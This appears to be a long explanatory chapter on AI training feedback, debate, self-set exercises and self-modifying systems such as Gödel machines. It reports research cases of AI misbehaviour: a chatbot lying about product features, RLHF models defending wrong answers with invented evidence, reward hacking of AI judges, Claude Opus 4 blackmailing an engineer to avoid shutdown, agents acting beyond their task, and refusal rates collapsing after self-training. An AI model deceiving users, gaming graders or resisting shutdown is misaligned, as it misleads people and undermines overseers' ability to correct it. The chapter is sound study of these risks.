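OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested a version of that idea with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customers, played by a language model, had to rely on what it told them. When customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell, until they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, a customer wanted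 a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three had it when none did. When customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and real value both rose. An online study with human participants also favoured the delayed ratings.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds evidence that RLHF makes models more indifferent to the truth, but it reuses Liang and colleagues' trained models for part of its tests, so the two results are not fully independent. The models were also small. Still, the shopping experiment supports Silver and Sutton's view that people should rate an AI's output after seeing its results, just as they should taste a cake before judging the recipe. This works less well when the outcome takes decades or cannot be undone. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the rating then depends on how well an AI system predicts that outcome.

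### Wrong answers that look right

Users spotted the flattery within days. A wrong answer that looks right is more dangerous because nobody complains about it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, using tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and compared answers from before and after RLHF, without telling the evaluators which was which.

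The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One imitated human judgements of the same kind of task, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This was fairly close to what people did, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct.

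| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements of the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. After RLHF, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests but failed more thorough ones. The evaluators missed these failures even though they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

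A re-examination of the code has since weakened this result considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the training program had cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passages at all. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so the model could learn almost nothing except persuasive writing.

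Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%, which is no better than guessing. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table, but they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators cannot check everything either.

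The human evaluators in the original study really were misled, so the study is still good evidence that training against an uninformed grader can produce convincing errors, though it can't reliably show how often ordinary RLHF does so. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and point out that it has already materialised in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### Teachers who cannot check the work

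In the repaired experiment, accuracy improved once the model could find the right answer and the reward model had the passage to check it against, which suggests that training rewards honesty under those conditions. A superintelligence would find right answers more often than any person, but its human graders would often be unable to recognise them.

A superintelligent AI might propose two treatments for a disease, based on biology that nobody else understands, and the graders might choose the one with the clearer explanation. The reward model learns from many such choices to score clear explanations highly, so training produces more of them, whether or not the treatments work. This can happen without the graders or the system intending to deceive anyone.

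If graders all make the same mistake, adding more of them only gives the reward model a more precise estimate of what people wrongly prefer. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that RLHF depends on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. A machine that defers to people because it is uncertain what they want would still have this problem if its main evidence were their approval.

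The two best-known replies are meant to give people an easier job than judging the answer directly. People can write down what makes an answer good and let an AI system apply those criteria, or listen to two AI systems argue about the answer.

### Writing the principles and delegating the grades

In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles called a constitution. An AI system reads two answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits the principles better. These choices replace the human comparisons in RLHF, and the rest of the training is much the same. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the AI gives the feedback but bases it on a text that humans wrote. It also reports that models trained in this or similar ways are less harmful and hallucinate less than models trained with RLHF alone.

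The constitution in the original 2022 paper had fewer than 350 words, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). The current one, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), is far longer because it gives reasons for the behaviour it asks for instead of only listing rules. It also has a bigger role. Anthropic says Claude uses it to write training conversations and model answers as well as to rank possible responses. People therefore hand over to Claude much of the work of producing data, along with the grading.

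The best recent evidence for this approach is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers. The researchers wanted to stop models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 had done this in up to 96% of trials. According to Anthropic's summary, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. Explaining the principles behind good behaviour worked better than giving examples alone, and doing both worked best. In the training examples, a user faced the ethical dilemma instead of the AI, so the models had not simply memorised the test. This is good evidence for teaching principles, but weaker evidence on whether an AI grader applies them correctly to work that people cannot check.

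In his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that AI systems now usually do the grading when developers train models to follow a written specification or constitution. He considers this very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covers. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned.

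Under this arrangement, people still write the constitution but no longer see how the grader interprets it. They can recover some control by splitting the constitution into parts they can inspect. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored criteria, whose weights people can adjust. But Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the criteria, so an AI had already interpreted the constitution before anyone adjusted a weight.

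### Judging a debate

An AI grader can also be fooled, and training rewards the model for fooling it. Debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the grader some help. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides which is right. A judge who could not find the mistake in a long proof alone may still be able to confirm it once the opposing system points to the line.

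Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. One language model solved each problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob". A weaker model judged whether Alice's answer was correct, voting eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

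Without Bob, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Adding Bob kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and the stability matters more. Developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, so they need a method that is safe to keep running.

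Debate only worked after the researchers limited Bob's criticisms to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this kind of exploitation by default. The limit prevents it but also stops Bob from properly explaining a complicated mistake.

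No person graded anything in that experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants, on whether people can serve as judges. The judges read debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the safety of "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose between two statements before and after reading, and about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, going from 45.8% to 65.3%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which is closer to ordinary RLHF.

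These are real improvements, but individual judges were still wrong more than four times in ten after hearing both sides, and guessing would be wrong five times in ten. A reward with that many errors can still be useful if the errors are random, since they average out over many judgements, but a model can learn to exploit systematic errors.

Replacing the human judges with AI does not reliably solve the problem. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. The gap in ability between debaters and judge also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

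Carro and colleagues' debaters had not trained to persuade these judges, and Kenton and colleagues' debaters trained against an AI judge. Long training against human judges would give debaters a stronger incentive to find arguments that work on people regardless of the truth. A word limit stopped Bob from winning by length, but people have many other biases, and the designers of a debate would have to discover them before the debaters did.

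## Absolute Zero: a language model that sets its own exercises

Human graders, AI graders and debate judges can all be fooled, and a model trained against them for long enough tends to learn how. A program that runs code is harder to fool, at least about what the code does. In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and two other institutions used such a program to train language models on exercises the models had written themselves. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the system the Absolute Zero Reasoner.

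Developers already used automatic checks to train models in mathematics and programming, but people still had to collect the problems. Zhao and colleagues wanted the model to set the problems itself, partly because a superintelligence might learn little from those set by people.

The "zero" in the name refers only to the exercises. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, but Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, language models that had already learned from a huge amount of text and code and could write simple programs. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

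### Three exercises from one program

Every exercise has three parts: a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Take a program that adds up the two largest numbers in a list. Given the list [3, 1, 4], it returns 7. The model practises working out whichever part is missing:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the list and has to predict the 7.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the 7 and has to find a list that produces it. Any such list counts, so [5, 2] is as good an answer as [3, 1, 4].
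- In induction, it sees several lists with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Half of the examples stay hidden until the grading, so a program that merely memorises the visible ones will fail.

The same model writes exercises as the "proposer" and attempts them as the "solver". The proposer sees a few of its earlier exercises and an instruction to write something different. The training software then runs the program in the new exercise in Python, a common programming language, to get the output, so the model can set a question without knowing the answer. The software throws out programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results on two runs. The collection of exercises grew from one program, which returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have managed without it.

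### The reward for a good problem

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and loses points for a wrong or badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

*r*(propose) = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

Suppose the solver tries each problem eight times. The proposer earns 0 for a problem the solver never solves, because there is no success to learn from, and 0.5 for one it solves four times. The proposer also earns 0 for a problem solved all eight times, since the model has nothing left to learn from it.

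Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but the proposer gets a reward of 0.875 for a problem solved once in eight attempts, compared with 0.5 for one solved four times. It gets nothing if all eight attempts fail, which is more likely for very hard problems. If the model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, there is a 43% chance that it fails all eight. For a problem with success chance *p*, the average reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is highest, at about 0.65, when *p* is roughly 26%. The best problem for the proposer is therefore hard but not extremely hard, and making more attempts per problem would make the best choice harder.

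The reward also changes as the model improves. Once the solver gets a type of problem right every time, the proposer is no longer rewarded for that type and has to come up with something else. The programs became more complex and more varied during training, although the reward formula includes no term for complexity or variety.

Most of the gain came from practising on problems with reliable answers, and less of it from learning to set them. In a test with the plain 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method raised the average benchmark score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and not the proposer, the score still rose to 45.4. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) doesn't train a proposer at all. A fixed model keeps rewriting the exercises, and the solver's results guide which versions to keep.

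### How it compares with human-made problems

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on standard programming and mathematics benchmarks, scored as percentages, and compared them with models trained on problems curated by people.

| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
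| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 28.5 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Absolute Zero | 31.6 | 6.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Curated problems | 33.7 | 7.2 | 20.5 |

Absolute Zero's main result was a score of 50.4, which beat the best earlier model of that size by 1.8 points without any human-made exercises. But the two models had different starting points. When both methods started from the plain Qwen model, the method using 57,000 curated problems won by 1.8 points, and curated problems also won on Llama. In mathematics alone, the best specialist scored 45.8, well ahead of Absolute Zero. I would therefore call the contest between self-set and curated exercises a draw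 at this scale.

 

Exercises the model set for itself worked about as well as human-made ones, which saves a great deal of human work. But the results show no sign of the advantage seen in Go, where the program that started without human games clearly beat the one that started with them.

The most surprising result is that Absolute Zero's two Qwen models practised only on short programs, yet gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, while models trained on curated coding problems gained 0.65 on average. Larger models also gained more: the coding model gained 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues describe an open dispute about whether this kind of training creates new ability or brings out ability the model had already absorbed from human text. If it mostly brings out existing ability, human text still limits what the model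 can do, and self-set exercises would not lead to superintelligence by themselves.

People had only partly withdrawn from one of the five places, the setting of exercises. They still chose the three types of exercise, wrote the formula for judging which problems are worth setting, and drew up the list of banned packages.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues report several worrying passages of reasoning from the Llama version during training. In one, which they flagged as a safety concern and call the "uh-oh moment", the model generated a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" function that would be very hard to work out. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

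The context makes the passage less alarming. The instructions told the model to write a difficult puzzle for a "test subject", as a kind of IQ test, and the reward favoured puzzles that the solver usually failed. The boast about outsmarting everyone exaggerates that assignment, and nothing suggests that the model acted on it. Still, no person had written or approved the exercise, and the automatic check tested only whether the program ran properly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system like theirs still needs oversight, but acknowledge that they did not work out how to provide it.

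### When the model also gives the grades

Python can grade an answer about a program, but not an essay or a medical opinion, so some researchers have let the model do the grading too. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model write answers and judge them, then trained it on its own judgments. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noticed training loop that was really recursive, because a better model would also be a better judge in the next round. They also trace the typical failure of such loops to this method. A model and a judge that share parameters also share mistakes, and later work found that self-rewarding training over-rewards errors the model is confident about.

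R-Zero (2025) uses a vote instead. It trains two separate models, a "challenger" that sets questions and a "solver" that answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give the challenger's reward as:

*r*(challenger) = 1 − 2·|*s* − ½| − a penalty for repeated questions

Here *s* is the share of attempts that agree with the winning answer. The reward is highest when half of them do, so this formula does favour the middle.

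Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, but five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15. The majority vote makes 12 the accepted answer. Training then makes the five wrong attempts more likely and the three right ones less likely, and the challenger receives a reward of 0.75 for a well-chosen question. Absolute Zero's check would have rewarded the three right attempts instead.

Voting works better than this example suggests, because wrong answers often differ from one another while right ones agree. In tests by Yu and colleagues with a newer Qwen model of 8 billion parameters, R-Zero raised the average over nine benchmarks from 49.9 to 53.7. Absolute Zero's average was 52.8, though Yu and colleagues took that figure from another paper, and Absolute Zero had practised only on code. Voting fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time, just as a panel of human graders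 fails when they all share a misconception. Such mistakes are probably more common on hard questions, which are the kind a challenger learns to generate.

Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of real change per round fell by 55%, and the revisions turned into rewording. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restore progress. Without such a check, developers can misjudge a system's progress from its own scores. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the scores a system uses to accept its own changes can rise while correctness measured from outside falls.

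### Where the gains stop

An outside check on the answers does not guarantee steady progress either. Yu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on R-Zero, report that both R-Zero and Absolute Zero often stop improving early and sometimes get worse. They say this happens because a model's biases feed back into its exercises and grow stronger, and because its questions drift toward the familiar when its underlying knowledge stays the same. Checking answers with Python can prevent biases from growing this way in questions about code, but it does not detect whether new exercises resemble earlier ones. Chen and colleagues describe a study of models learning to program in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes to nearly zero, even though real tests checked every program.

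*Survive or Collapse* (2026) argues that filtering the exercises matters more for preventing such collapses than changing the reward, which is the usual approach. When the researchers strictly filtered which self-made exercises entered the training pool, self-play stayed stable under every reward they tried, including one based only on the model's agreement with itself. Without the filter, none of these rewards prevented collapse. Giving the proposer access to true answers made things worse if the solver still graded itself by agreement. The proposer then supplied clean, orderly exercises, on which the solver learned even faster to agree with itself about wrong answers.

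In Absolute Zero, Python checks whether each exercise is valid and whether each answer is right. People tend to notice the answer checking, but screening the exercises may do more to keep training stable, which would change the usual argument for outside checks. Inspecting the rules for admitting exercises may also be less work for people than grading answers, and they could do it even when there are far too many answers to grade.

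Yu and colleagues put a little human material back with a method called R-Few. It shows the challenger up to five human examples before it writes a question, and mixes some human questions into the solver's practice. It also restricts practice to questions that the solver gets right 30% to 70% of the time. The human examples came from a random 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
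|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the collection | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the collection | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, the full collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did slightly better with about 11,600 human examples than with all 232,000, while the smaller model did best with the full collection. Two model sizes are limited evidence, but the results fit the idea that stronger models need fewer human examples but still need some.

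### Models that learn from models' text

The models described so far learned from checked answers. A simpler kind of self-teaching trains each model to imitate text from the previous one, and its best-known risk is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained this way over many generations first lose the rare parts of what they learned and eventually degenerate.

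The rare parts go first because a model's output can omit them by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the disease, in which case neither the successor nor any later model in the line learns about it. Any rare fact, style or opinion can be permanently lost this way in any generation.

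It can come back if the original human documents stay in the training data, which later work found largely prevents collapse. Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops degrade, but that developers don't need to run them. Nobody yet knows how little outside material is enough. Collapse is therefore a good reason to keep human data, but it is only weak evidence that AI-written data must ruin a model.

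Subliminal learning is harder to guard against. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists containing only numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. Misalignment could pass between models in the same way. The effect appeared when both models had the same starting model and mostly vanished otherwise. Self-teaching usually meets that condition, because the model that writes the material and the model that learns from it are the same or closely related.

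A person reading such lists will find nothing to remove. Automated screening is not enough either, because Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that AI-written training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### What self-training did to safety

The models from the Absolute Zero project have also provided some of the clearest measurements of how self-training affects safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four of these models before and after self-training. Three of the tests measure how often a model responds safely to harmful requests. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, measures how often a model refuses to write malicious code, and was given only to the two coding models.

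| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. On the first three tests they dropped by 2.7 to 11.6 points, and the coding models almost completely stopped refusing to write malicious code. Shao and colleagues repeated the training, measured safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually. The exercises contained no openly harmful material.

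The study cannot show that the self-made exercises caused the decline in safety, because Shao and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version, not with one trained on human-made coding problems. Pu and colleagues point out that even harmless additional training can weaken a model's safety, so human exercises might have done similar damage. The models also had weak safeguards to begin with, since the coding models refused fewer than a third of the malicious requests before any self-training. A more likely explanation is that the training rewarded only correct answers and did nothing to preserve safe behaviour.

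The problem also occurs in large models, and without any change to a model's parameters. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters, which saved strategies from past tasks in a memory and read them before new ones. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4% with no further training. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It then began to favour refunds because they pleased the customer, much as ChatGPT had learned to flatter its users.

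Remedies have only partly helped. A short round of safety training after the self-training raised the 7B base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. Telling the 480-billion-parameter agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests before any self-made change takes effect, keeping an earlier safe version to return to, and requiring a person to review any attempt to change the system's basic goals or safety constraints.

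## The Gödel machine: whether a program that rewrites itself keeps its goals

Shao and colleagues recommend safety tests and human review before an AI's change to itself takes effect, but both can miss a harmful change. Two decades earlier, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a much stricter safeguard: a program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

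No practical system works this way, but the design is still useful for stating exactly a question about all recursive self-improvement (RSI). If a program both writes and approves its own changes, will its later versions pursue the same goals as the first?

### A rewrite only after a proof

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms, which are statements that people write before the machine runs and that it treats as true. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the rewards and costs, what people know about the environment, and the goal.

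The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives a number to each situation. Schmidhuber's standard example is:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *s* is the complete state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment, *r* is the reward at each time step, *t* is the present and *T* is the end of the machine's life. E is the expected value. Utility is therefore the expected total reward from now on.

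The proof searcher also writes candidate programs that could rewrite the machine. A candidate runs only if the searcher proves the following statement about a moment *t*₁ in the near future:

*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit* = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit* = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit in the machine's memory. The machine runs the candidate if this bit is 1 and carries on as before if it is 0. The sign ⊕ means "the same state, except for this bit". So the searcher has to prove that switching has a higher expected reward than not switching.

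This condition is hard to meet, because a machine that doesn't switch keeps searching for something better. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns one point per step. If it installs a rewrite that takes 50 steps to install and then doubles the rate, it earns 1,900 points, compared with 1,000 if it never changes. But if another 100 steps of searching would find a rewrite that triples the rate, waiting earns 2,800 points. The machine then can't prove it should install the first rewrite, unless that rewrite leaves it free to find the second.

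Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that running it has higher expected utility than waiting for any alternative the search might produce. The result is relative to the axioms and the utility function, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. It also covers later rewrites. If a change allowed some future version to ruin the machine, the expected reward would be lower, and the machine could not prove that the change was worth making.

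The machine can even rewrite its utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. It therefore can't adopt a bogus goal that gives large rewards for nothing.

People teach a Gödel machine only at the start, when they write its first code and define what counts as better. After that, the machine makes and approves every change, including changes to the part that approves changes.

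### Why no practical system works this way

Schmidhuber had to answer the objection that programs could not prove difficult theorems without human help. Systems such as AlphaProof have since weakened that objection, and the bigger difficulty now is writing down what to prove. A Gödel machine that ran a chatbot would need axioms about how hundreds of millions of people respond to its answers, and a formula for how good each response is. The axioms can allow for a range of possible environments, but the proof is only as good as that range. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes this objection to all agents based on proof, arguing that they have to assume how probable different environments are, so their proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

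Some rewrites are easy to justify. Schmidhuber's example is a change that makes one of the proof searcher's subroutines twice as fast. The machine can prove that this is worth the brief time it takes without calculating the utility of making the change or of not making it. It is far harder to prove that a change to billions of parameters will make a neural network more useful for the rest of its operation.

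A Gödel machine ignores any change to itself that it cannot prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber doesn't think this should worry us, because people couldn't do much without a proof either. But people accept most changes to software without a proof, because the new version did well in tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system named after Schmidhuber's, also uses tests instead of proofs to judge changes to its own code.

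*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) showed what each approach can miss. The paper studies "gates", programs that accept or reject a proposed update. Its simplest measure of success is whether a program eventually stops and gives the answer 1. Suppose the old program has run for a year without an answer, and a new one gives the answer 1 at once. The new program is an improvement only if the old one would never have given that answer. No proof system can prove this in every case where it is true, so a gate that requires proofs accepts no bad updates but fails to accept infinitely many good ones.

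Other designs cannot fully solve this either. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. This is a worst case, and good gates are still possible for more limited kinds of update.

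Tests with a time limit avoid this trap but can let a system gradually get worse. Suppose the first program solves ten tasks, all too slowly for the test, and scores 0. Each update makes the program fast at one task and breaks one it still solves slowly. After five updates the score is 5, but the program can solve only five tasks at any speed, down from ten. Every update passed the gate without anyone trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

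The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not an automatic procedure. The impossibility result therefore gives no reason to leave people out, though it doesn't show that they judge updates well.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A proof-based machine has another problem when it builds a successor that also relies on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the "Löbian obstacle", after a theorem by Martin Löb. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

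Suppose an AI system, the builder, acts only when it can prove in a logical system *T* that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The builder cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, it would hardly need a successor.
2. It therefore needs a general argument: the successor will act only if *T* proves that the action is safe, so the action will be safe.
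3. That argument assumes that whatever *T* proves is true. The builder has to prove this assumption within *T*, because it accepts no other proofs.
4. Löb's theorem rules this out. If *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* can already prove *P* itself.
5. If *T* could prove the assumption for every statement, it could do so for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

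The builder can't trust its successor's reasoning in general, even though both reason the same way. The builder can't prove that its own reasoning is sound either.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence *L* that means "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". If *T* proved *L*, it could also prove that it had done so, and would therefore prove *P*. *T* can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that if it proves *L*, it proves *P*. Suppose *T* also proves that if it proves *P*, then *P* is true. Then *T* proves that if it proves *L*, *P* is true. That is what *L* means, so *T* has proved *L*, and therefore proves *P*.

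The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the builder a stronger logic than its successor, such as one with an extra axiom that the successor's system is sound. But the successor's own successor then needs a still weaker system. If the first machine starts with 50 such axioms, the fiftieth successor has none left, although each generation was supposed to be more capable than the last.

Researchers have found several better solutions, all of them partial:

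- *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with two constructions of an endless chain of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of logical strength.
- In an approach called parametric polymorphism, the level of trust is an unspecified number instead of a fixed one, so it doesn't visibly run down. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* discusses agents of this type that can always build others like themselves. The results cover agents that meet a fixed standard or improve on a fallback plan, but not agents that look for the best possible plan.
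- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it.

Another option is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) built on this with preliminary proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers have no reason to modify themselves. The proofs assume that the world is "fair", meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it is built, and that the agent's separate decisions fit together.

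An agent's decisions can fail to fit together. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, red is the better choice each time. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself to choose green both times. Demski and colleagues rule out these cases by assumption. They find the result unsatisfying, since the agent trusts itself only because it assumes that its decisions are good.

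The Löbian obstacle takes away the strongest guarantee anyone has proposed that a self-taught system will stay safe through many generations. AI systems can still improve themselves, because today's developers don't ask for this kind of proof. But without it, people have to rely on evidence about each new version, or on the system having its own reasons to keep its goals.

### When an agent protects its goals

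The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would have reason to preserve its goals. A goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also work toward it. A system whose goal is to win at chess would therefore avoid changing itself in ways that remove that goal. If he is right, goals might survive self-improvement without human supervision.

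Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. Their example is an intelligent chess program that receives a reward for winning and plays through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the program type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Whether it does this depends on how it evaluates the future.

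| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Takes into account that a change to itself will alter its behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | Gives itself an easier goal |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | May change itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Keeps its goal |

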